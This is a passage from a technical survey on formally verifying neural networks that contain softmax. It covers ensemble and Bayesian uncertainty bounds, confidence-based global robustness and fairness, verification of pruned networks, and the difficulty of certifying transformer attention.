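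The meaning of a threshold also depends on the scale of the logits. One digit network recognized a 7 correctly with a confidence of just 23%. Softmax gives the same figure when the top logit is 1 higher than nine equal logits, so low confidence need not mean that the network is close to changing its answer. Afzal and colleagues' strong robustness test took effect at 57.5% confidence. All the digit images started below that level, so the property held trivially for them, and the researchers had to choose lower thresholds for these networks.

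### Averaged probabilities in ensembles and random networks

Upper limits lose their advantage when an ensemble averages its networks' probabilities. Each network's log p_i is concave in its own logits, but the average can have several peaks, for example when one network favors the cat at one end of the input set and another favors it at the other end. Bounding each network separately and averaging the bounds is valid, but it allows a different worst-case input for each network, even though they all receive the same input.

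Wei and colleagues instead put all the networks in an ensemble into one optimization problem, with convex lower bounds and concave upper bounds on each softmax output. They measured how bad the ensemble's uncertainty estimates could become under attack, using two standard scores for which lower is better. The negative log-likelihood is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, so its worst case occurs when p is smallest. The Brier score sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Finding its worst case means maximizing a convex function, so they replaced each square with a straight line above it, which adds further error.

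They trained ensembles of five networks and bounded both scores for the first 100 test images. For digits, the average negative log-likelihood without an attack was 0.105, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.90 for the correct digit. The table gives the proven upper bounds, first with linear softmax bounds from earlier work and then with one of the new pairs:

| Largest pixel change | Linear bounds | New curved bounds |
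|---|---|---|
| 2/256 | 0.265 | 0.251 |
| 3/256 | 0.442 | 0.420 |
| 4/256 | 0.726 | 0.690 |

A value of 0.690 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.50, so the better softmax bounds made only a modest difference. They also raised the running time from 11 to 92 seconds per image with a general-purpose solver. Some of the looseness in the result comes from the ReLU relaxation inside each network, and better softmax bounds cannot remove it.

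For ten-class photographs, the guarantees stopped being useful even at small pixel changes. With changes of 3/256, the best proven upper bounds were 2.43 for negative log-likelihood and 1.11 for Brier score. A model that always gives every class 10% scores 2.30 and 0.90, so the bounds could not rule out that the attacked ensemble did worse than this.

A Bayesian neural network has random weights, and its prediction is the average of the softmax probabilities over those weights. Networks that use Monte Carlo dropout switch off random units at each run and average the softmax probabilities over the runs. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for verifying both kinds of network.

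The method splits the problem by layer. Take a network that maps an input x to hidden values h = f(x) and then to logits z = g(h), and let c(z) be the probability to bound. For any two functions λ_1 and λ_2,

c(z) = [c(z) − λ_2(z)] + [λ_2(g(h)) − λ_1(h)] + λ_1(f(x))

because the added terms cancel. The verifier now drops the links between x, h and z and maximizes each of the three parts separately over its own range. The sum of the maxima can only be higher than the true maximum, so it is a valid upper bound. If a layer is random, the verifier uses the average of λ over that layer's outputs.

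In standard optimization theory, such functions are linear and are called Lagrange multipliers. Berrada and colleagues allow any function, hence the name functional multipliers. They proved that the best choice, which sets λ_2 equal to c and λ_1 to the average of c over the second layer, gives the exact answer. But this choice makes the first two parts zero and leaves the original problem in the third, so the exact answer is no easier to compute this way. In most experiments they used linear functions and accepted a looser bound.

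Even with linear functions, the first part contains a softmax. When the first part is at its maximum over a box of logits, each logit is at its lower limit, its upper limit or a stationary point in between, so checking 3^n combinations for n classes finds the maximum. A cluster of processors can check the 59,049 combinations for ten classes in milliseconds, but this approach is infeasible for 1,000 classes.

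On a dropout network trained on ten-class photographs without regard to verification, the new method raised the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-100 from 0% with plain bound propagation to 29.5%. An attack lowered the AUC only to 67.4%, so the true worst case could be far better than the guarantee. For a Bayesian digit classifier, the share of 500 test images with a robustness proof rose from 60.2% to 74.6%, but each image took almost nine minutes longer.

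For random input noise, Berrada and colleagues added an exponential term to the first multiplier so that the bound could use the shape of the noise distribution as well as its range. This raised the guaranteed AUC for digits against letters from 5.6% with linear multipliers to 23.2%. All these guarantees depend on the ranges that bound propagation supplies for each layer. If those ranges are wide, the method can fail to prove a true property however well it handles the softmax. The method also requires random quantities to have a limited range, so Berrada and colleagues cut off the bell-shaped weight distributions of the Bayesian networks at three standard deviations, and the proofs apply to the networks with that cutoff.

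## Comparing two inputs or two networks by confidence

A bank may want a proof that a tiny change in the data could not alter the decision for any loan applicant, including those not in any test set. This property, called global robustness, compares two inputs that can both lie anywhere in the input space. No useful classifier satisfies it in its plain form.

### Why global robustness needs a confidence condition

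Plain global robustness requires a classifier to give x and x′ the same class whenever they differ by at most ε in each coordinate. If a classifier labels one image a cat and another a dog, then moving in a straight line from the first to the second, in steps no larger than ε, must change the class at some step, which violates the property. Only a constant classifier satisfies it, as Boetius and Leue (2023) note in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*. Boetius and Leue describe two repairs, limiting how far the scores may move or adding an output class that means "not robust here".

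Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the softmax confidence instead. For a threshold t, they require:

if |x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i for every i, and the confidence at x exceeds t, then x and x′ have the same class

At a decision boundary the top two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above 1/2. A threshold above 1/2 therefore exempts the inputs closest to the boundary. The property then limits how quickly the confidence may fall. For example, a network with one input x and logits (x, 0) has confidence above 0.75 in the first class when x is above ln 3 (about 1.10), and its class changes at 0. With t = 0.75, the property holds for any ε up to ln 3. With logits (10x, 0), it holds only up to about 0.11.

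Global fairness has the same form, except that the inputs x and x′ must differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender and agree on everything else, up to a tolerance. Boetius and Leue consider this kind of criterion too simple, because a network that never receives the sensitive attribute satisfies it automatically, but its decisions can still be unfair.

### Verifying two copies as one network

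A counterexample to these properties is a pair of inputs, so a single run of the network cannot violate them. Self-composition turns the problem into an ordinary query by combining two copies of the network into a larger one that takes (x, x′) as input and returns both outputs. A standard verifier can handle the closeness condition because it is linear.

Boetius and Leue place a small network before the copies to generate the pair of inputs from one input and a shift. Another small network after the copies computes a number that is nonnegative exactly when the property holds. Both small networks use only standard operations such as minimum and maximum, so they add no approximation.

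The composed network has twice as many ReLUs as a single copy. If k ReLUs are unstable in each copy, the worst-case number of on/off patterns grows from 2^k to 4^k.

### A piecewise-linear stand-in for softmax

The confidence condition still contains softmax, which Marabou, the solver that Athavale and colleagues use, cannot encode. Let m be the smallest logit margin of class i over its n − 1 rivals, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) be the sigmoid. The rivals' exponentials add up to at least the largest of them and at most n − 1 times the largest, so

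σ(m − ln(n − 1)) ≤ p_i ≤ σ(m)

The margin m is piecewise linear, but the sigmoid is not. Athavale and colleagues replace it with 35 line segments whose error s is at most 0.005. Marabou has no if-then-else construct, so they select the right segment with minimum and maximum operations. They approximate the confidence by computing the lower bound with these segments and subtracting s.

To find the largest possible error, write a = exp(−m). The two bounds are then 1/(1 + (n − 1)a) and 1/(1 + a), and they are furthest apart at a = 1/√(n − 1). Adding the segment error gives

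b = (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2s

Without the 2s, this is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.50 for ten.

The approximate confidence can be lower than the true one but never higher, so Athavale and colleagues test it against t − b instead of t. Every input whose true confidence exceeds t passes this lower threshold, which ensures that the verifier checks every relevant pair. With t as the threshold, the verifier could wrongly skip an input whose true confidence is 0.9 but whose approximate confidence is 0.75.

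Their soundness theorem also requires the approximate confidence to exceed 1/2, which ensures that the approximate and real networks choose the same class. With ten classes, t − b is below 1/2 for every t, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. They restrict the method to networks with two to five outputs.

### Robustness and fairness on small networks

Athavale and colleagues trained networks of up to 50 neurons on four tabular datasets. The German Credit network classifies loan applicants as good or bad risks. They proved this network globally robust for confidence thresholds above 0.75, even for large input distances, and found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7. A binary search found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds. They proved the other three networks robust for thresholds above 0.5, in at most 50 seconds per query.

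They also proved the German Credit network fair with respect to gender and age at a threshold of 0.5, in about 10 seconds each. For the network trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they found a counterexample for ethnicity at a threshold of 0.99. The proof at 0.999 took almost three hours and covers only predictions with more than 99.9% confidence.

Because COMPAS has three classes, the approximation means that a counterexample to the query for 0.99 or 0.999 may have a true confidence up to 0.17 below that threshold. The researchers ran the network on the counterexample that Marabou returned and found a confidence of 0.969. The network is therefore unfair for thresholds below 0.969 and fair above 0.999, and the method cannot decide the range in between.

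These properties also hold trivially if the network's confidence never reaches the threshold. A proof is therefore of little use unless the network often reaches the threshold and its confidence roughly matches its accuracy.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) avoids softmax by defining confidence as the logit margin over the runner-up, which mixed-integer programming can express exactly. Its tool searches for the smallest margin above which a given change to the image never changes the class. With a three-hour limit, the tool's lower and upper bounds on that margin were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. However, with more than two classes, the same margin can correspond to very different softmax confidence levels, as in the previous section.

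### Comparing a network with its pruned version

Engineers often prune a network before deployment, removing some of its weights or neurons to make it smaller, and may then train it further. They want to prove that the smaller network still behaves like the original. A small numerical difference between the outputs does not guarantee the same class. For example, the logits (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) differ by only 0.01 in each entry but have different top classes. Requiring both networks to choose the same class for every input in a large region usually fails, because pruning shifts the decision boundaries.

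*Revisiting Differential Verification* proposes a weaker property and a tool, VeryDiff, to prove it. The property requires the pruned network to predict the same class as the original wherever the original's confidence is at least t. Relying on the original's confidence is reasonable if the user already trusts that network.

VeryDiff replaces the confidence condition with the necessary test from the previous section, which is a set of linear inequalities:

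z_i − z_j ≥ ln(t/(1 − t)) for every other class j

For the classes cat, dog and fox and t = 0.9, this requires the cat logit to exceed each of the other two by at least ln 9, about 2.20.

The inequalities also admit some inputs with lower confidence. If the original network's logits are (2.3, 0, 0), both margins satisfy the inequalities, but the confidence is only 0.83. If the pruned network labels this input a dog, the verifier finds a false counterexample, because the property does not apply below 0.9. Splitting the input region further would not remove it, since the looseness is in the precondition, not in the bounds on the network. The counterexample does show that the property fails for a threshold of 0.83.

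Proofs remain valid because every input with a confidence of at least 0.9 satisfies the inequalities. If the two networks agree on all inputs that satisfy the inequalities, they also agree on these high-confidence inputs. The sufficient test from the previous section would be unsafe here. For three classes, it requires margins of at least 2.89, so it would exclude an input with logits (2.4, 0, −10), whose confidence is 0.92, and the verifier could miss a disagreement on that input.

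The smallest confidence that the inequalities admit occurs when every margin is exactly ln(t/(1 − t)). It is t/(t + (n − 1)(1 − t)). The table shows how far this lies below t, next to the worst-case error of the earlier softmax approximation without its segment error:

| Classes | Earlier approximation | Linear test, t = 0.9 | Linear test, t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
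| 5 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

The linear test is tighter because it depends on the threshold, while the earlier method uses one error bound for all thresholds. With 100 classes and t = 0.9, the advantage almost disappears.

### Tracking the difference between the networks

VeryDiff bounds each network with zonotopes, which represent every value as a center plus a weighted sum of symbols that each range from −1 to 1. Shared symbols capture correlations between values, which interval arithmetic cannot express. Zonotopes pass through linear layers exactly, and each unstable ReLU adds a new symbol for its approximation error.

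Bounding two networks separately discards most of the information about what they have in common. For example, if a ReLU's input x ranges from −1 to 1, the zonotope replaces max(x, 0) with 0.5x + 0.25, plus an error of up to 0.25 in either direction. Two identical networks get separate error symbols, so the bound on the difference between their outputs is 0.5, although the true difference is 0.

VeryDiff therefore carries a third zonotope, which bounds the difference directly. If the two networks have values x and y before a linear layer, with weights W_1 and W_2 and constants b_1 and b_2, the difference after it is

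W_1(x − y) + (W_1 − W_2)y + (b_1 − b_2)

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other terms add the difference introduced by the new layer. At a ReLU, the difference between the outputs always lies between 0 and x − y, so the ReLU never enlarges it. If the two networks are identical, the bound is 0 at every layer.

At the output, VeryDiff solves a linear program for each ordered pair of classes, or 20 programs for five classes. Each program constrains class k to pass the margin test in the original network and maximizes the lead of another class j over k in the pruned one. If no maximum is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the tool tests the candidate counterexample on the actual networks and, if it is not a real counterexample, splits the input region. VeryDiff is incomplete because it splits only along input dimensions.

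The confidence condition also makes the difference zonotope useful. Suppose pruning changes a margin by at most 2. If the original network's margin is at least 2.20, the pruned network's margin is at least 0.20, so the class cannot change. If the original's margin is known only to be at least 0, the pruned network's could be −2, so the bound doesn't rule out a change of class. In experiments, tracking the difference slowed down proofs that the two networks' top classes always agree.

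The main test of the confidence property used networks that classify particle jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks must run in real time, so pruning is attractive. VeryDiff proved 77 queries and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 18. On queries that both solved, *Revisiting Differential Verification* reports a median speedup of 324.5 times for VeryDiff. Alpha-beta-CROWN obtained guarantees for only 10 of the pruned networks, and VeryDiff matched or lowered the confidence threshold for each. For three of those 10, neither tool got the threshold below 99.99999%, which is too high for the guarantee to be of much use. The speedup may shrink when pruning changes the weights more. In tests of numerical equivalence, alpha-beta-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples on digit networks.

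### Using differences to compare two inputs

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, brought this method back to global robustness. Their tool, TwoSafe, compares one network on two inputs, so the difference no longer starts at 0. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45e_0 + 0.05e_1,  x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e_0 + 0.05e_2

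The shared symbol e_0 sets the pair's position, and the other two symbols move the two inputs up to 0.1 apart. Together they describe exactly the allowed pairs. TwoSafe splits the range of a symbol rather than the input range, because checking 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 separately would miss the pair 0.49 and 0.51. Splitting e_0 gives the overlapping input ranges 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1.

The researchers also introduced a symmetric property, which requires the predictions to agree only if confidence exceeds the threshold on both inputs. If a small change to an input moves the prediction from dog at 95% confidence to cat at 60%, the original, asymmetric property fails at a threshold of 80%. The symmetric property allows this change, which suits a system that rejects predictions below 80% confidence.

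They tested TwoSafe on a particle-jet network with five classes, an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, and a network with 561 inputs that recognizes human activities from sensor data. The table gives the time to a proof, with a limit of two hours:

| Network | ε | Threshold | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle jets | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | 58 s |
| Particle jets | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s |
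| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | 11 s |
| Activities | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7.2 s |

The 2024 method proved none of these. On the particle-jet network it returned false counterexamples at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, and on the activity network it ran out of memory. TwoSafe also searched for inputs that reach each threshold, to rule out trivial proofs. It found such inputs for every network except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may cover no inputs.

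## Finding which part of attention makes verification hard

Inside an attention head, a verifier has to approximate both the softmax and the products on either side of it. Replacing softmax with a simpler normalization removes only the error from approximating the softmax. Whether the replacement is worth a loss of accuracy depends on how much of the difficulty comes from the softmax.

### A loose bound without any softmax

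Suppose a head's query and key both equal x, a number between −1 and 1. The score is x², which lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that uses only the range of each factor must allow for −1 times 1, so it computes bounds of −1 and 1 for the score.

If the head has a second key whose score is always −0.5, the first key always scores at least 0.5 higher, so its softmax weight is at least 0.62. A verifier using the loose range can prove only that this weight is at least 0.38, even if it handles the softmax exactly.

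Bounding each product in the score separately also misses cancellation between them. If the query is (x, x) and the key is (y, −y), with x and y each between −1 and 1, the score is always xy − xy = 0, but separate bounds give a range of −2 to 2.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of loss in a test that leaves out the softmax. The goal is to prove that a head always gives its largest weight to the same position. Softmax preserves order, so comparing the scores is enough. In a first layer that reads its inputs directly, the difference between two scores is a quadratic polynomial in the input perturbations. The method keeps this polynomial so that terms can cancel, then bounds each remaining term, using the fact that a square is never negative.

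At all six perturbation sizes tested on a small model, the method proved the property as often as an attack failed to break it. CROWN's rate was 7.5 to more than 40 percentage points lower, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to lost correlations between queries and keys.

### The case against softmax

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) write in *Vertex-Softmax* that softmax attention makes transformers harder to verify than feedforward networks. Softmax makes every weight depend on every score, and verifiers usually approximate it without considering how later layers use the weights.

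The proposed remedy is to optimize exactly over the score box, the set of independent lower and upper bounds on one query's scores. On a model that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, this raised the share of correctly classified images that were certified from 20.3% to 77.8%. The score ranges still came from CROWN, so better bounds on the query-key products cannot explain the gain.

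Other work on transformers attributes more of the difficulty to the products. Shi and colleagues identify two obstacles that were not present in earlier verification problems: operations that combine several varying quantities, and dependence between positions. Liu and colleagues single out the dot products in attention as a challenge absent from classic networks.

### Why the query-key product is hard in the worst case

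Ataei (2026) argues in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the query-key product is what makes attention hard to verify, and proves several results to support this. The results concern one head with fixed weights, whose input tokens vary within given sets. The task is to find the largest value of some linear function of the head's output, such as the head's direct contribution to a logit margin.

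Softmax by itself is not very sensitive to changes in the scores. If the scores change from s to s′, the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest entries of s − s′. This limit does not grow with the number of keys.

The problem becomes NP-hard once the query and a key both vary in boxes, even with only two tokens. The proof starts from maximum cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

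A list u′ represents the division, with an entry of 1 for each vertex in one group and −1 for each vertex in the other. For an edge between vertices i and j, the difference u′_i − u′_j is 2 or −2 if the edge runs between the groups, and 0 otherwise. A matrix Q with two rows per edge computes these differences, and a second list of signs, u, can be chosen so that none of them contributes a negative amount to u·Qu′. The largest value of u·Qu′ is therefore four times the maximum cut. Letting the entries of both lists take any value between −1 and 1 does not raise this maximum, because the expression is linear in each entry and so is largest at an end of that entry's range.

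Ataei puts u in the query token and u′ in the other token. The weight matrices are chosen to give the other token the score u·Qu′/T, where T is the sum of the absolute values of Q's entries. The query token's score for itself is 0. With values of 1 for the other token and 0 for the query token, the head outputs

1 / (1 + exp(−u·Qu′/T))

For a triangle, T is 12. At most two of the three edges can run between the groups, so the largest value of u·Qu′ is 8 and the largest output is 0.66. In general, an algorithm that decides whether the output reaches a given level could also decide whether a graph has a cut of a given size.

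The softmax here only converts the score into a weight that increases with it. The problem would be just as hard with any other normalization whose weight strictly increases with the score over this range.

Approximating the maximum is also hard in general. Ataei considers two-token heads of this kind whose score can vary over an interval of length 1.12 to 2, enough to change the ratio of the two weights by a factor of about 3 to 7. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always return an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most 1/200 of the output's range. Such an algorithm would approximate maximum cut more closely than is possible in polynomial time if P ≠ NP.

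These theorems cover worst-case heads, and a trained head need not resemble a maximum cut problem. ReLU networks are also NP-hard to verify, yet complete verifiers settle many queries about them. The proofs also depend on boxes, whose corners encode the possible cuts. The maximum is easy to compute when two tokens lie in balls centered at zero and the values are fixed, but the complexity is unknown for balls with more keys or varying values.

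### When an exact answer is affordable

If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary independently, Ataei shows how to compute the exact worst case in polynomial time, with the softmax still in place. Let s_j be the score of key j and h_j its value along the chosen direction. The output is a weighted average of the h_j, and it reaches a level λ exactly when

sum over j of exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) ≥ 0

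With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token. The algorithm maximizes each term separately and adds the results. If the total is negative, no input reaches λ. Repeating this for different values of λ narrows down the maximum.

For example, suppose one key has score t and value 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1, and the other has score and value 0. At λ = 0.6, the sum is exp(t)(0.4 − t) − 0.6. Its maximum is −0.2, at t = 0, so the output never reaches 0.6. At λ = 0.5, the maximum is 0, so the largest output is 0.5.

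The method works for boxes, ellipsoids and lists of points. It took a median of 0.13 seconds per case on attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

Verification is also tractable when each word can be replaced only by candidates from a given list, even if the query word can change. The algorithm solves one fixed-query problem for each candidate query word. With 20 words and 10 candidates for each, it solves 10 problems instead of checking 10^20 possible inputs. This method applies directly to a first-layer head. In later layers, every vector mixes information from all the words, so there is no short list of candidates for each position.

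### First-order and second-order certificates

When the query varies over a continuous set, a practical verifier has to use an upper bound on the true maximum. Ataei calls this bound a certificate and its distance from the maximum the gap, and asks how fast the gap shrinks as the perturbation radius ρ goes to zero.

The output moves by an amount proportional to the radius ρ. A first-order certificate has a gap that is also proportional to ρ, so it can overestimate the movement by the same percentage however small ρ is. A second-order certificate has a gap proportional to ρ², so its percentage error approaches zero as ρ shrinks. To make the gap 100 times smaller, the radius must shrink by a factor of 100 for a first-order certificate but only 10 for a second-order one.

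Ataei's first-order certificate starts from the range of each attention weight and the highest possible value of each key. It then shifts as much weight as these ranges allow to the keys with the highest values. This takes 1.4 seconds for a million keys, but it ignores the link between a key's weight and its value. In the example above, the key's weight is highest at t = 1 and its value is highest at t = 0. The certificate combines the highest weight with the highest value and returns 0.73 instead of 0.5.

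Reducing the range of t does not fix this. If t goes only from 0 to 0.1, the gap is 0.025, while the true output moves by 0.028. Any method that uses only the ranges of the scores and values has the same problem, even if it optimizes exactly over the score box, because a different head could have the same ranges and reach the combined maximum.

The second-order certificate therefore includes the products as variables. One large matrix X holds the product of every pair among the token perturbations and attention weights. For any actual input, X is positive semidefinite, meaning that v·Xv is never negative for any vector v, so the solver's matrix is required to be positive semidefinite too. This constraint links each weight to the values that can occur with it.

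For the softmax, the solver uses the same bounds as Qin and colleagues, with the exponential curve as the lower bound and a straight line as the upper bound. The line's error shrinks with the square of the width of the range it covers. Ataei proved that the whole gap shrinks at least as fast as ρ², and gave an example in which it shrinks no faster. In that example the query is fixed and the remaining gap comes from the straight line, so the softmax approximation still limits the best certificate in the paper.

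### Why bounding one operation at a time loses precision

CROWN and similar methods replace each nonlinear operation with its own linear bounds. For example, the true maximum of x² + y² over a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin is 1. A straight line that lies above x² at both −1 and 1 must be at least 1 at x = 0, whatever its slope, although x² is 0 there. The same holds for y². Both errors occur at the center of the disc, so they add up and the bound on the sum is at least 2. With d squares, the bound is at least d, while the true maximum stays at 1.

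Layer normalization rescales each token vector inside a transformer, using a variance, which is a sum of this kind. For GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, Ataei calculates that bounding the squares separately overestimates the variance's second-order term by a factor of 767.

The theorem covers what remains of a function after subtracting its linear approximation. Ataei tested it on 132 such remainders from GPT-2 layers, where it predicted a median looseness factor of 140. At the smaller radii, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted size. When the softmax counted as one operation, the products of attention weights and values, together with the feedforward activation function, accounted for 79% to 92% of the predicted size. On this measure, neither the softmax nor the query-key product was the largest source of error.

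### Results on GPT-2

The main experiment covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short texts. Each token vector that a head reads could move within a ball whose radius was a given percentage of the vector's length. The table gives the median gap as a percentage of the output's full range of movement. Alpha-CROWN is a version of CROWN that optimizes the slopes of its bounding lines.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | Alpha-CROWN | Conic certificate |
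|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 1% | 11% | 9% | 2.2% |
| Varying | 0.2% | 19% | 16% | 1.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic certificate, which takes the better of the first-order and second-order bounds, was tighter than CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. With a fixed query, both gaps shrank roughly with the square of the radius, so CROWN's gap stayed between 4 and 5 times as large. With a varying query, that ratio grew from about 8 at a radius of 0.1% to 22 at 1%.

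The extra precision takes much more computing time. With five keys, CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, while the conic certificate took a median of 22 seconds when the query varied. With thirteen keys, the median solving time was 382 seconds.

The second-order theory also applies only to perturbations below about 0.4% of a token's length, because GPT-2's attention scores are so sensitive. A bound on one head does not prove anything about the model's prediction, which depends on every head and layer.

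### How far the two views conflict

Ataei asks which operation makes verification hard for every possible algorithm, while Rezazadeh and Davoodi ask which operation causes existing verifiers to miss the most proofs. Their solver supports Ataei's point that the softmax step is easy in isolation, since it solves that step exactly in little more time than it takes to sort the keys. They also acknowledge that any tighter bound must use the links among scores or between scores and values.

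The two kinds of error also compound. Zhang and colleagues represent the query-key product exactly before simplifying it to save computation, yet they list interval bounds on the softmax as the dominant source of error. That error can grow exponentially with the width of the score range, so a loose product bound, which widens the range, can also make the softmax error much larger.

In a test on a model with two transformer layers, they added constraints to their bounds one at a time and measured the average width of the output range:

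| Constraints used | Perturbation 0.01 | Perturbation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 4,481 |
| Attention weights add up to 1 | 0.70 | 656 |
| Layer normalization identity | 1.10 | 8.3 |
| Both | 0.70 | 7.6 |

Only the softmax constraint helped at the small perturbation, while layer normalization mattered far more at the large one. The averages cover only three inputs, but they show that the main source of looseness can change with perturbation size, even for one model.

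The disagreement is therefore about which part of attention to fix first. A new normalization could allow proofs that now fail because the softmax bound is loose, but it would leave the query-key product in place.

### Locating the problem in a particular model

A user can test this before retraining anything. The test compares the verifier's bound with the worst output that an attack finds, and repeats the comparison on simplified versions of the network:

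1. Run the verifier and the attack on the original network and record the gap between them. If the attack finds a counterexample, no better bound will help.
2. Fix the query vectors in the suspected heads at their values for the original input. Let the keys and values vary, and measure the gap again.
3. Fix the attention scores as well. The weights are now constants, and each head is a linear function of its values.

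The gap is a better guide than the bound, because fixing part of a network limits what it can output, which would tighten even a perfect verifier's bound. The results are useful only for diagnosis, since a proof about a simplified network does not carry over to the real one.

A large drop in the gap at step 2 suggests that the query-key product causes much of it. The GPT-2 results already include this step. Fixing the query reduced CROWN's median gap from 217% to 11% at a radius of 1%. Ataei fixed the whole query token, including its own key and value, so a little of the drop may have other causes. Step 3 would remove the remaining 11%, because CROWN is exact for a linear function over balls, so that remainder comes from the softmax and the products of attention weights and values.

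Step 2 can make the softmax look better than it is. On GPT-2, letting the query vary made the range of the log attention weights about 2.4 times as wide, and a wider range also loosens the softmax bound. To check for this, the user can leave the query free and give the verifier narrower score ranges. Ataei used semidefinite programming to compute ranges that were a median of 3.3 times narrower than those from a standard inequality. If narrower ranges close the gap, the model needs better product bounds and can keep its softmax.

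If the drop comes at step 3, the user still has to find out how much of it comes from the softmax and how much from the weight-value products. Solving the softmax exactly over the same score box shows the softmax's share, because any improvement must come from the softmax bound. Rezazadeh and Davoodi ran this comparison on tiny networks. With a single attention row, the exact solution tightened the final bound by 0.048 and left a gap of 0.205, of which 0.157 came from loose bounds on the values. With two rows, it tightened the bound by 0.168 and left a gap of 0.379.

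Any gap that remains after step 3 comes from outside the attention heads. In another of the tiny networks, with a ReLU layer after the attention, the bounds on the later layers accounted for the entire remaining gap of 0.625, so changing the attention normalization would not have helped.

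## Bounding softmax when it stays in the attention layer

By the time a verifier reaches the softmax in an attention head, it usually has a score box, with limits l_j and u_j on the score of each key j. From these it must bound the weights p_j, or rather a combination of them,

c_1 p_1 + ... + c_K p_K

where K is the number of keys and c_j measures how much the value of key j adds to the logit margin. A proof needs the lowest value this sum can take.

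The running example has three keys with scores in [0, 1], [0, 1] and [−1, 0], and coefficients 0, 1 and 2. The exact minimum of the softmax-weighted sum of the coefficients over this box is 0.425.

### Interval bounds on each weight

The simplest method bounds each weight separately, in the same way as an output probability with separate logit ranges. For the lower bound, the score of key j is at its minimum and all the others are at their maximum:

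p_j ≥ exp(l_j) / (exp(l_j) + sum over k ≠ j of exp(u_k))

Swapping the limits gives the upper bound. In the example, p_1 and p_2 lie between 0.212 and 0.665, and p_3 lies between 0.063 and 0.333. Inserting the lowest p_2 and p_3 gives a bound of 0.339.

No actual set of weights reaches this value, because even with p_1 at its maximum, the three weights would add up to only 0.94. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires the weights to sum to 1, which Shi and colleagues had not done. The remaining 0.06 must go to key 2 or key 3, and assigning it to key 2, which has the smaller coefficient, raises the bound to 0.398. The rest of the error comes from key 2's score, which must be 0 for p_1 to reach its maximum but 1 for p_3 to reach its minimum.

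Bounding score differences instead of separate scores often tightens the intervals, as it does for logit margins. Intervals take almost no computation, but they don't track how the attention weights depend on the input. To preserve that dependence, CROWN needs bounds on the weights that are linear functions of the scores.

### Splitting softmax into simple steps

Shi and colleagues obtain linear functions by breaking softmax into four operations and relaxing them one after another:

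1. Bound each exp(s_j) from above by its chord, the straight line between its values at l_j and u_j, and from below by a tangent.
2. Add these bounds to get bounds on the denominator. This step adds no error.
3. Bound the reciprocal of the denominator in the same way, with a chord above and a tangent below.
4. Multiply exp(s_j) by the reciprocal, using the linear bounds on products that the verifier already has for queries and keys.

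In step 1, the verifier keeps the tangent point t at or below l_j + 1, even when a larger t would fit the curve better. A tangent to the exponential at t crosses zero at t − 1, so if t were greater than l_j + 1, the lower bound on exp(s_j) would be negative for some scores. The bound on the denominator could then reach zero, and step 3 would fail.

Bonaert and colleagues avoid step 4 by using the form of softmax that depends only on score differences:

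p_j = 1 / (sum over k of exp(s_k − s_j))

This leaves only exponentials, a sum and a reciprocal, but the differences can have wider ranges than the scores. For example, if two independent scores each vary by 1, their difference varies by 2. The chord that bounds an exponential from above quickly gets looser as the range widens.

Suppose the score difference between two keys lies between −2 and 2. At a difference of 0, the exponential is 1, but the chord gives 3.76. The resulting lower bound on the weight is 0.206, while the true weight is 0.5. The upper bound is 0.912, which is looser than the 0.881 from plain intervals. Each step uses a valid line close to the best available for that step, but composing the steps can give a looser bound than using no linear bounds.

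### Curved bounds and their tangent planes

Wei and colleagues keep the curves for as long as possible. Let S be the sum of exp(s_k − s_1) over all keys, so that p_1 = 1/S, and let S′ be the same sum with every exponential replaced by its chord. If p_lo and p_hi are the interval bounds on p_1, then

1/S′ ≤ p_1 ≤ p_hi + p_lo − p_hi·p_lo·S

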